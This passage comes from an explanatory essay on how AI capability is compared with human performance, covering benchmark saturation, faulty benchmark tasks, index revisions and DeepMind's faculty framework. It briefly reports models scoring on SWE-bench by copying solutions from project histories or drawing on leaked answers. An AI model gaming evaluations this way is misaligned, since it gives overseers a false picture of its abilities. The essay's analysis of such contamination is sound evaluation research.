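The index has no human level because its makers calibrated it only on AI models, so a benchmark counts as difficult when AI models do badly on it. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a test of competitive programming, instead uses difficulty ratings that the contest site Codeforces calculates from human contestants' results. A contestant rated 2,000 has a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 2,000. A model's successes and failures on those problems give it a rating on the same scale, which shows where it would rank among the contestants. Nobody has comparable human results for most of the benchmarks in Epoch's index.

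### Average people, experts and one gold medallist

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to fill this gap by treating groups of people as if they were models. Its researchers collected human scores from published studies, sorted them into tiers, and applied Ho and colleagues' method to the human and model scores together.

| Tier | Capability | Closest comparison | Human scores behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
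| Average human | 0.55 | Passed by AI in late 2022 | 3 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus | 4 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | Just above GPT-5 (2.81) | 2 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Far above GPT-5 | 2 |

The researchers got this sensible-looking order only after removing eight of the 38 benchmarks. The eight were mostly tests of common sense and simple visual reasoning, on which ordinary people do well and AI models used to do badly. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts.

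This happened because researchers usually give different tests to different people. Members of the public take the common-sense tests and get most of the questions right. Skilled generalists take tests such as GPQA Diamond, on which highly educated people from outside the field scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. The index's difficulty estimates were based on AI models' scores, which made the common-sense tests look hard, so ordinary people got a lot of credit for passing them. When the researchers filled in estimated scores for the tests each group hadn't taken, most of the expert groups moved above the average human, who still ranked higher than seemed plausible.

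Because of the removal, the table compares people with machines on technical and scientific questions and leaves out the kinds of question on which people have the clearest advantage. The researchers acknowledge that the result covers only technical and scientific skills. A commenter objected that AI obviously hasn't overtaken the average person, since average people still have jobs. The researchers replied that they were comparing accuracy on closed questions, not the ability to do someone's work.

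Even for technical skills, the evidence for some tiers is very thin. The top performer's 4.53 rests on two scores of 90%, one from the best player of a geography-guessing game and the other from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medallist was tested on a sample from a whole mathematics benchmark, but the study uses the score for only the hardest fifth of the difficulty levels. This is too little evidence to conclude much from the gap between GPT-5 and the top performer. Among the other tiers, one of the experts' three scores is an estimate by the benchmark's makers, and one of the committee's scores is a rate of agreement between experts, not a test result.

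### Is one dimension enough?

Among AI models alone, a single number for each model summarizes its benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula of Ho and colleagues accounts for 81% of the variation on average, but its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, the geography game, where Google's Gemini models did better. This is weak evidence that the companies concentrate on different skills.

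Factor analyses of benchmark scores support this. Ho and colleagues describe one by Greg Burnham, who used much the same data as theirs and found that two components explain most of the differences between models. The first roughly matches the index. He calls the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong programming with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Claude models. The Policy Lab cites four other studies that found a small number of underlying skills, such as reasoning and following instructions. Krakauer's analysis found that the common factor became less dominant after reasoning models arrived.

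A single score hides some differences between models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both score 150 on Epoch's index, rounded to the nearest point, but a company choosing between them for programming or for reading charts would need their results on the individual benchmarks. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very good in its own field.

The choice of benchmarks affects the axis too. Mathematics and reasoning are probably over-represented among the 38, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. The overall rate of progress is fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 in their main estimate. They also found that models looked 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks whose results companies advertise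 than on those they don't, a gap equal to about a fifth of a year's progress. A difference that size could easily be chance.

For anyone interested in AGI, the more serious limitation is that a factor analysis of AI models can find only abilities on which those models differ. If every model retains nothing between sessions, they all score zero on memory, and memory can't appear as a factor. AI models can therefore show one strong common factor and still share a huge capability gap.

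One dimension of capability clearly isn't enough once the data include people as well as models. Ordinary people beat many models at abstract puzzles, but the same models beat ordinary people at graduate chemistry. On a single scale, whoever has the higher capability should do better on every benchmark.

### Four scales instead of one

The Policy Lab's researchers responded with a second study, finished at the end of August 2026, in which each test-taker has four abilities instead of one. For each benchmark, the study weights the four abilities, adds them up, and compares the total with the benchmark's difficulty. The curve starts at the score expected from guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options per question. The study also increases the number of human tiers to nine, including two for secondary-school students.

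The researchers named the four scales after the benchmarks that depend most heavily on each.

| Scale | Typical benchmarks | The best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions, FrontierMath | Above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | Long programming tasks, freelance projects | Reaching skilled generalists in summer 2026 |
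| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, visual physics puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Older question-answering | Common-sense and reading questions | Below people, but nobody has tested the newest models |

On this evidence, AI reaches human level at different times on different abilities. Every model on the science scale since 2023 is above the human tiers, while on fluid intelligence the best models have only recently passed the average person, if they have at all. The researchers' extrapolations put most of the remaining crossings in 2027 and 2028. They think the science result owes more to breadth of recall than to any ability to do research. On one set of chemistry questions, specialists with doctorates scored 43% and the best model scored 81%, but few chemists need to remember the whole of chemistry.

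The four-scale version predicted held-out scores far better than the single axis did. Nearly nine-tenths of that improvement came from the extra scales and the rest from added assumptions. This is good evidence that measuring people and machines together requires more than one dimension.

It is much weaker evidence for these particular four, because the data don't determine a single answer. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without extra assumptions, different runs of the calculation produced different sets of scales. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and skilled generalists at least as good as average people. They also had to assume that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the scales, but four placed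 the human tiers differently from the other six. In those four runs, the best models are still below the average person on fluid intelligence and have nearly passed every human tier on agentic tasks. Both placements fit the scores equally well.

The results also depend on the assumption about experts more than they appear to. The study lists no scores for domain experts on the puzzles that define fluid intelligence. Experts lead the machines there because the study assumes they can't be worse than skilled generalists, whose position is based largely on a 98% score by science and engineering graduates on the original ARC-AGI. The three benchmarks that best define the agentic scale have no human scores. The closest substitute is a 72% score by computer science students on OSWorld, a test of computer use, so the finding that AI has just reached the level of skilled generalists in this area needs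 much better data.

The fluid intelligence result may also be out of date already. The study appeared just before OpenAI reported a score of 95% on ARC-AGI-2, where its figure for the average person is 60%.

The researchers' formula lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, but they also tried versions that don't. A strict version, in which a benchmark needs all its abilities at once, never produced a stable result. A compromise between the two worked only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. These results give some support to doubts that the weakest ability should determine the total, though with so little data a more complicated formula might fail even if it were correct.

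### How far is full mastery?

Epoch's index has no finishing line, but a related method does. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AGI-Elo*, rate individual test cases instead of whole benchmarks. They borrow the Elo system from chess and treat each attempt at a question as a match between the question and the model. A model that fails an easy question loses more points than one that fails a hard question, and a question that beats strong models gains points. After enough matches, both have ratings on one scale:

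Chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((question's rating − model's rating) / 400))

Mastery of a task can then be defined as a stated chance of success on its hardest case. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the hardest question had a rating of 2,446 and the best model of early 2025 had 2,159. The model was 287 points short of an even chance of answering that question correctly, and 1,085 points short of a 99% chance.

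The second number is less alarming than it looks, because most of it comes from the definition. Going from an even chance to a 99% chance always takes 798 points on this scale, whatever the task. The method also depends heavily on one test case, and a question with a wrong answer key could easily be mistaken for the hardest, because good models would keep being marked wrong on it.

One of Sun and colleagues' six tasks, planning a car's path through recorded traffic, included a human expert. They rated the expert at 2,252 and the best AI at 2,041, while 99% mastery required 3,071. The AI was 1,030 points short of mastery but only 211 behind the expert. The expert had slightly less than an even chance of handling the hardest case.

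## What happens when saturated benchmarks dominate an assessment?

Suppose an assessment has ten tests, and a system scores 95 on eight of them and 10 on the other two, for an average of 78. Doubling both weak scores to 20 would raise the average to 80. Its developers would gain more by ignoring the weaknesses and removing the last few errors on the other eight tests, which would raise the average to 82.

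The people running the assessment may decide that the eight easy tests have become useless and replace them with eight new ones on which the system scores 10. The average drops from 78 to 10, although the system has not changed.

The 78 can make the system look close to general intelligence when it mostly reflects how many tests of things the system already does well are on the list. The drop to 10 looks like a retreat, and it has the same cause. An average depends on both the system and the list of tests, and someone who sees only the total can't tell which of them changed. (A fitted index like Epoch's is less affected, because easy tests barely move it.)

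### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks for language models. They collected most of them from 61 reports by AI companies, keeping text-based tests that appeared in at least five reports. They recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, size and languages, and whether its answers are public.

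They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but still low, they call it stagnated. Their formula uses the best score, s₁, the fifth-best score, s₅, and the number of questions, n:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Saturation index = e^(−R²)

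SE is the standard error, which estimates how far apart two scores might be by chance. R is the gap between the two models' scores, measured in standard errors. The index is 1 when there is no gap and approaches 0 as the gap grows.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

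By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. But the count depends on an unusual choice in the formula, which uses the square root of the number of questions where a standard error would normally use the number itself. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest to dominate. This treats MATH-500 as if it had 22 questions. With all 500, its index would be 0.14, which they would class as low. When they tried the ordinary version on the whole collection, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band out of five.

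The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near the ceiling. LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, got 0.99 although the best models scored only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. I read the 29 as the number of benchmarks that did not clearly separate the leading models, whether or not those models had mastered the tasks.

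Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the mean saturation index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. The 42.9% may be more striking than the increase, since it means that many tests can no longer separate the best models within two years.

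Once the researchers allowed for age, popularity, measured by citations, correlated only weakly with saturation (0.22), which could easily be chance. A regression that combined all the factors accounted for 88% of the variation, and its most consistent predictors were age and the number of questions. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the formula, because the same five scores give a lower index on a longer test.

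The paper concludes that expert curation helps a benchmark last but that keeping the test data private doesn't. The evidence for both claims is weak. Expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, but crowdsourced ones were much older on average, and the paper gives no figure for the advantage. One of its two examples of a durable expert-made test is ARC-AGI, but models have since scored above 90% on the first two versions. Only four of the 60 benchmarks kept their test data private, too few to show that privacy makes no difference.

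Even if the result on privacy holds up, publishing the answers could still be harmful. A private test can saturate because models have become better at the task. Keeping the answers private can't prevent that, but it can make a high score more believable.

### What is left at the ceiling

A score of 95% can mean that a system has mastered the task, and Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is good news in that case. But the system may have seen the answers during training, or the other 5% of the questions may be faulty, so even a perfect system couldn't score higher.

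Audits of two programming benchmarks found both problems at once. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. For each one, a model has to change the program's code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

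*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. To find out whether the models or the problems were responsible, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each problem. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Most often, the hidden tests required details that the problem never mentioned. In one task, the tests called a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gave the function another name failed. In another, the description covered only one bug, but the tests covered three.

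That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that failed all of these and solved the rest would score about 84%. So although the best score of 80.9% seemed to leave 19 points for improvement, a better programmer may have been able to gain very few of them.

Leaked answers push scores the other way. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6 points if each counts as a full pass. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced a setting that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Google's model gave details of one task when given only the task's identification number.

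OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety made the same switch on its public dashboard, as it describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But SWE-bench Pro had similar faults. Its best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

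OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which two groups reviewed separately. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The real share could be higher, because neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

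We can check that estimate against the best score. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, but a score of 80.3% means passing about 587, so at least 56 passes must have come from broken tasks. Some tests accepted incomplete solutions, and a model may sometimes guess an unstated requirement. Models may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

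OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral auditor. But it published examples that others can check, and its audits weakened the credibility of tests on which its own models had done well.

### FrontierMath before and after its correction

Scores on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier, had one of the fastest rises on record. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores come from different sets of problems, so they are not directly comparable.

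In a May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The figure rose to 42% after human checks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the changes of 12 June corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

Nearly all of the rise to 97.6% has some explanation other than the correction. A score of 5% on the original tier means that a model solved two or three problems. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible, solving two or three of the 31 sound ones would have given a score of 6 to 10%, so the errors lowered scores at launch by only a few points.

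The errors mattered more as models improved. With 19 impossible problems out of 50, no model could have scored above 62%, and an observer might have thought that AI had reached its limit in mathematics. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a company blog, reports that the correction raised all scores and left the rankings mostly unchanged. A faulty test can therefore rank models correctly but mislead readers about how much the models can still improve.

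Epoch had handled an earlier correction well. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the old answers. The other had an error in the problem statement, so Epoch retested every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. The adjusted scores remained comparable because Epoch applied the corrections to older models too.

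It is harder to tell whether 97.6% amounts to mastery. Most of the problems are unpublished, which makes accidental leaks less likely, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. That isn't evidence that Astra trained on the answers, but a new set of problems that OpenAI had never seen would be a much better check than another run on this one. Comparing future models would also require new problems, because Astra's score is consistent with 40 correct answers out of the 41 private problems (the other two of the 43 are public), which would leave only one to improve on.

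### Why easy-to-grade tests pile up

Both SWE-bench benchmarks use tasks that programs collected from the histories of software projects. Programmers had already described the problems, fixed them, and written tests for the fixes, so this method could produce hundreds of automatically graded tasks with little work. OpenAI blames the method for many of the faults, because the programmers wrote their tests to check one particular change, often after long discussions that the model isn't shown.

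There is no ready supply of material for testing how well someone manages a difficult client over three months. An expert has to invent each case, someone has to play the client, and another expert has to judge the result. Specialists write the tasks for OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and trained reviewers grade the responses, an approach OpenAI describes as "resource-intensive". When researchers choose tests by what is available, they usually end up with many sets of questions and few long projects.

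Automatic grading affects an average in two ways, because it makes a task easier both to test and to train on. Companies can generate practice puzzles for ARC-AGI, for example. The abilities that appear on the most tests are therefore likely to be the ones that companies can train most easily. If eight of our ten tests have answers a computer can check, the system's scores of 95 on those eight are not a fair sample of what it would score on everything people do.

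Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between multiple-choice tests and tests with open answers. Many open answers, such as a number or a program, are as easy to check automatically as multiple-choice ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoided this bias by starting with a list of abilities and then looking for tests. Someone who started with the popular benchmarks might never have noticed that GPT-5 scored 0 for long-term memory storage.

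The balance is shifting, because language models can now grade work that used to need a person. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-Briefcase, a test that industry experts built around business projects lasting several weeks. Panels of AI judges grade the documents a model produces. But the model does each task in a separate run, without its own earlier work. Where a later task depends on an earlier one, the testers may supply a standard version of the earlier documents. This keeps the comparison fair but removes much of what makes a long project difficult.

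### An index that replaced its tests

Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of about ten tests, which journalists often use to say which model is ahead. The firm kept changing the tests as models improved, and its version history for 2026 shows how quickly.

| Version | Month | Removed or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Tests of general knowledge, contest mathematics and contest programming |
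| 4.1 | June | A test of following instructions, and older tests of computer use and customer service |
| 4.2 | September | GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions |
| 4.3 | September | The newer tests of computer use and customer service |
| 5.0 | October | Tests of office work, scientific programming, long documents and expert knowledge |

By October, none of the ten tests in January's version remained in its original form, mostly for good reasons. VentureBeat describes the January version as a move towards testing work that people get paid to do. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it, and raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40% to make cheating harder.

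The new scores can't be compared with the old ones, though. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63, the highest on the index. In September, on version 4.3, it gave the same model 51, while Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead with 53. The best score had fallen by 10 points, a smaller version of the drop from 78 to 10. Someone who compared the two best scores would conclude that AI had become worse, in a month when two stronger models came out.

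Changing the tests can also change the gap between two models' scores. At launch, Astra scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably on version 4.1.1, which was in use at the time. The next day, on version 4.2, Astra was 4 points ahead, and on version 4.3 it was 6 points ahead. All three results may be correct, since the newer tests gave more weight to things Astra does better. But the measured gap then depends on a choice of tests that has nothing to do with either model.

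We can't make new scores comparable with old ones by adding 12 points to each, because the shift was 12 points for Opus 5 but could be larger or smaller for a model with different strengths. A better method is to run several old models on the new tests and publish both sets of results. Artificial Analysis rescores many current models, so comparisons within one version are sound, but it is misleading to quote scores from two versions without saying so.

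Artificial Analysis knew that updating its index would disrupt comparisons with older models. It said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, and changed course only because models were improving so fast. Waiting longer would have preserved those comparisons but made it harder to distinguish the new models.

Even small technical changes can move the scores. When the firm switched to newer AI graders in August, the same models scored slightly higher.

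### What each remedy distorts

We can try the main remedies on the invented system, which scores 95 on eight tests and 10 on two. For the last row of the table, we assume that people score 90 on every test and add up the points by which the system falls short of them.

| Method | Original system | Both weak scores doubled | Eight strong scores raised to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 78 | 80 | 82 |
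| Average without the saturated tests | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Average weighted by remaining room | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Total shortfall below people (lower is better) | 160 | 140 | 160 |

Dropping the saturated tests makes progress on the weaknesses easy to see, since doubling the scores on the remaining tests doubles the total. But the total no longer counts the eight strengths. A system that scored 10 on all ten original tests would get the same total as this one, although it could do far less. New tests may also have faults, as people found when they moved from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro.

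Weighting by remaining room keeps every test but gives more influence to those on which the system has more to gain. A score of 95 gets a weight of 5, and a score of 10 gets a weight of 90. This measure is unusable because a system's total can fall when it improves. As the last column of the table shows, if the system improves from 95 to 100 on the eight strong tests, their weights fall to zero and its total drops from 25 to 10.

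Fixing the weights in advance solves this. With the original weights, perfecting the eight strong tests raises the total from 25 to 26, and doubling the weak scores raises it to 34. But someone has to update the weights as systems improve, and each update breaks the comparison over time, as a new version of an index does. The method also can't distinguish real room for improvement from faulty questions. SWE-bench Verified appeared to have 19 points of room, so questions that rejected correct answers would have increased its weight.

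Easy tests can't inflate a measure that counts only the shortfall below people. If we added ten more tests on which the system scored 95, the shortfall would still be 160. Very hard tests on which people also do badly would add little or nothing to it. However, the measure ignores any lead over people, and it needs human scores, which Akhtar and colleagues say are often unavailable or inconsistently measured. It also depends on the choice of baseline, as the number of gaps did for Systems A and B.

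The total shortfall can also rise when the system hasn't become worse. If we replaced the eight easy tests with eight on which people score 90 and the system scores 10, the shortfall would jump from 160 to 800. On a graph of the total, the system would appear to have suddenly become much worse, even though the new tests had revealed weaknesses it already had.

All of these methods allow evaluators to keep the old tests, which can show when a new model has lost abilities that its predecessor had, for example because its developers trained it hard on something else. If our system fell from 95 to 80 on one of the eight tests, the ordinary average would fall by only 1.5 points, and people might not notice. The 15-point drop would be obvious if that test's score were reported separately. Artificial Analysis already does something like this with IFBench, the test of following instructions, which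 it removed from the index in June but still runs on new models.

For that purpose, it doesn't matter that the best models all score about the same, but leaked answers would be a problem, because a model that remembers them could still score 95 after losing the ability the test was supposed to check.

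## Which people should an AI system be compared with?

Anyone who counts an AI system's gaps has to decide which people to compare it with. In the invented example below, a system takes five tests. In the last column, people get credit for a question if any leading expert can answer it.

| Test | System | Median adult | Well-educated adult | Typical specialist | Best experts pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
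| Contract law | 70 | 30 | 45 | 75 | 95 |
| Graduate chemistry | 80 | 25 | 35 | 60 | 90 |
| Translating Finnish | 92 | 2 | 5 | 90 | 99 |
| Planning a long trip | 60 | 55 | 65 | 80 | 95 |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 40 | 75 | 78 | 85 | 98 |
| **Number of gaps** | | **1** | **2** | **3** | **5** |

The system has one gap compared with the median adult and five compared with the pooled experts. The last two columns don't describe any real person. The typical specialist is a lawyer in the first row and a chemist in the second, and the lawyer would probably do no better at chemistry than other well-educated adults.

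### One score, two human levels

The choice of comparison group also changes how real results look. OpenAI reported a score of 95% on ARC-AGI-2, 35 points above its figure for the average person. But *ARC Prize 2025* reports that people with no training could solve every task in the set, and the AI was 5 points short of that 100%.

Both human figures can be right, because a group solves more tasks than its members do individually. ARC Prize tested each task on a small group of at most ten people. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of solving any task, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people solves it is:

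1 − 0.4ⁿ

If each person independently has a 60% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 84% for two people and 99% for five. The group of five looks almost perfect even though each member fails 40% of the puzzles. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so a real group's score would rise more slowly as people are added, but it would still be higher than the average member's.

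The choice also affects when a gap counts as closed. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% in December 2025, below both human figures. By 3 February 2026, another system had reached 72.9%, which closed the gap with the average person. The gap with the pooled figure remained even after OpenAI's result seven months later.

### Google DeepMind's proposal

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out how Google DeepMind thinks the comparison should work. They argue that earlier efforts, citing Chollet's and the AGI Score among others, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. They list ten "faculties", drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. The first eight are building blocks, and the last two combine several of the others.

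| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and interpreting sights, sounds and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience, study or instruction |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
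| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching approach |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions to problems in particular fields |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding appropriately |

Each faculty has many parts. For example, memory includes remembering to buy milk when you get to the shop, and attention includes noticing an unexpected change while you are busy with something else.

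Unlike the AGI Score, this list has separate entries for attention, metacognition and social cognition. It also includes control of a body, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out. Speed isn't one of the ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it separately across all ten. So GPT-5's slowness, which lowered its AGI Score by 7 points, would not count as a weak faculty here.

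The two groups also treat workarounds differently. Hendrycks and colleagues don't give a model credit for long-term memory if it only rereads its notes. Burnell and colleagues assess what a system can do, not how it does it, so by their standard any system that reliably keeps track of information over time has memory.

The proposed measurement has three stages. First, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be *held out*, or kept private, so that the system can't have seen the solutions. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Each faculty needs several kinds of task, because a quirk in one format can raise or lower scores. Some tasks should be easy for people and hard for AI, and others should challenge the most capable people.

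In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults, to capture the range of human ability, but they want everyone in it to have at least an upper secondary education, roughly an American high-school diploma. They add this condition because they also want to know how a system would manage in real situations, which often require knowledge and skills that people develop through schooling. This standard is lower than the AGI Score's "well-educated adult", and much lower than that of DeepMind's own *Levels of AGI*, which compares systems with skilled people.

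Even the schooling requirement can change a result. Suppose a system scores 100 on a test where the average for all adults is 100, which puts it at the median. If adults who finished secondary school average 103, with a standard deviation of 14, the same score puts the system at about the 42nd percentile of that group.

The third stage produces the cognitive profile, in which the score for each faculty is the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

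### Why below the median counts as a weakness

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system that falls below the sample's median on one or more of the ten faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested, but Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before concluding much, since no sample includes the full range of human ability.

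They considered requiring the third system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, which would be a somewhat stronger test. They object that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. A maximum also tends to rise as more people take the test, so the standard would depend on how many people the testers could afford to test.

A system with even one weak faculty fits the first profile, because its strengths can't offset the weakness. If most people in the sample learn better than the system, it doesn't match the generality of human intelligence, however well it reasons. Burnell and colleagues also suspect that every faculty is important for some kind of real work. For example, a system that can't plan would probably struggle with long, multi-step tasks.

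The first reason is nearly true by definition, but the second is a prediction, and they acknowledge that researchers still need to test it. The median is also a crude cutoff. Half the people in the sample are below it on any faculty, and hardly anyone would say that a person at the 49th percentile for attention has a significant cognitive weakness. A system at the 49th percentile and one at the 1st would both have the first profile, though the one at the 1st is far more likely to have trouble. The percentages show this difference, so readers can use them instead of the label.

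### The competition and its winners

Burnell and colleagues believe that existing tests aren't good enough to produce such profiles. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a post on Google's blog, Burnell and Kelly (2026) therefore invited the public to design new ones in a competition on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests. The competition covered the five faculties with the largest shortage of tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Prizes totaled $200,000. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and Google planned to announce the results on 1 June.

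Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from July, describes GAUGE, one of the four grand-prize winners. GAUGE tests whether a model detects its own uncertainty and acts accordingly. A model might correctly report low confidence in an answer but give it anyway when abstaining would have been better. The company's researchers used GAUGE to test eight leading models with questions in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. The press release gives no human results.

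A winner in the executive-functions track did try the test on people, but only a few. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games whose rules or goals change partway through. In one game, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. A Claude Haiku model spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake" but kept building, on the grounds that it had to finish what it had started.

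In the other set of games, players must work out which creatures are strong against which opponents. These games were difficult for some leading models, but all five human testers found them quite trivial. This is useful evidence of a gap, but five testers are too few to establish a percentile. Even if all five had won every game, the success rate among people in general could be much lower. If it were 55%, five people would all win a given game about one time in 20.

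The competition has produced new tests, but nobody seems to have used DeepMind's method to publish a full ten-faculty profile of a real system. The profiles in the framework paper are hypothetical.

### The closest thing to a measured profile

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) compares real models with people on part of this range. Isaac Galatzer-Levy, who led the study, is also a co-author of the framework. The researchers adapted the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test, for six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Clinical psychologists scored the models' answers against the results of the people used to standardise the test. The average person scores 100 on each part of the test.

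The models' scores were very uneven. In verbal comprehension and working memory, they were generally at or above the 98th percentile. In perceptual reasoning, which involves completing patterns and spotting what is missing from a picture, five of the six were below the first percentile. The sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81, which is at the 10th percentile. In verbal comprehension, it scored 145, higher than 99.9% of people.

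All six models had a significant weakness by DeepMind's standard. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study covers only a few of the ten faculties. The researchers had to leave out tests that require drawing or handling objects, so they couldn't calculate a score for processing speed.

Newer models might perform quite differently. To track later progress, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote 428 new questions, some far too hard for people. People taking the Wechsler test have to remember at most nine digits, but the longest sequences in the new version have 1,600 items. The odds that a Gemini model would answer correctly rose more than 50-fold between 1.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro. The models improved more slowly at finding the missing part of a picture.

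The new test has no human scores. The researchers calibrated it on models because the human scale was too narrow for them. Models scored near the top in language and memory and mostly near the bottom in perception. So we know that Gemini 3.1 Pro is much better than its predecessors, but not whether it has passed the median adult in perceptual reasoning. Human scores would have been most useful there, because the older models scored below most people.

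### What would make the conditions fair?

Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to have the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools, but identical materials don't always create the same task.

In the usual version of the Wechsler test of memory for digits, a person hears the digits once and has to hold them in mind. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues turned the items into prompts, so a language model can consult the digits while it answers. Its task is closer to copying than to remembering, so a score above the 98th percentile doesn't mean that the model has a better working memory in the human sense.

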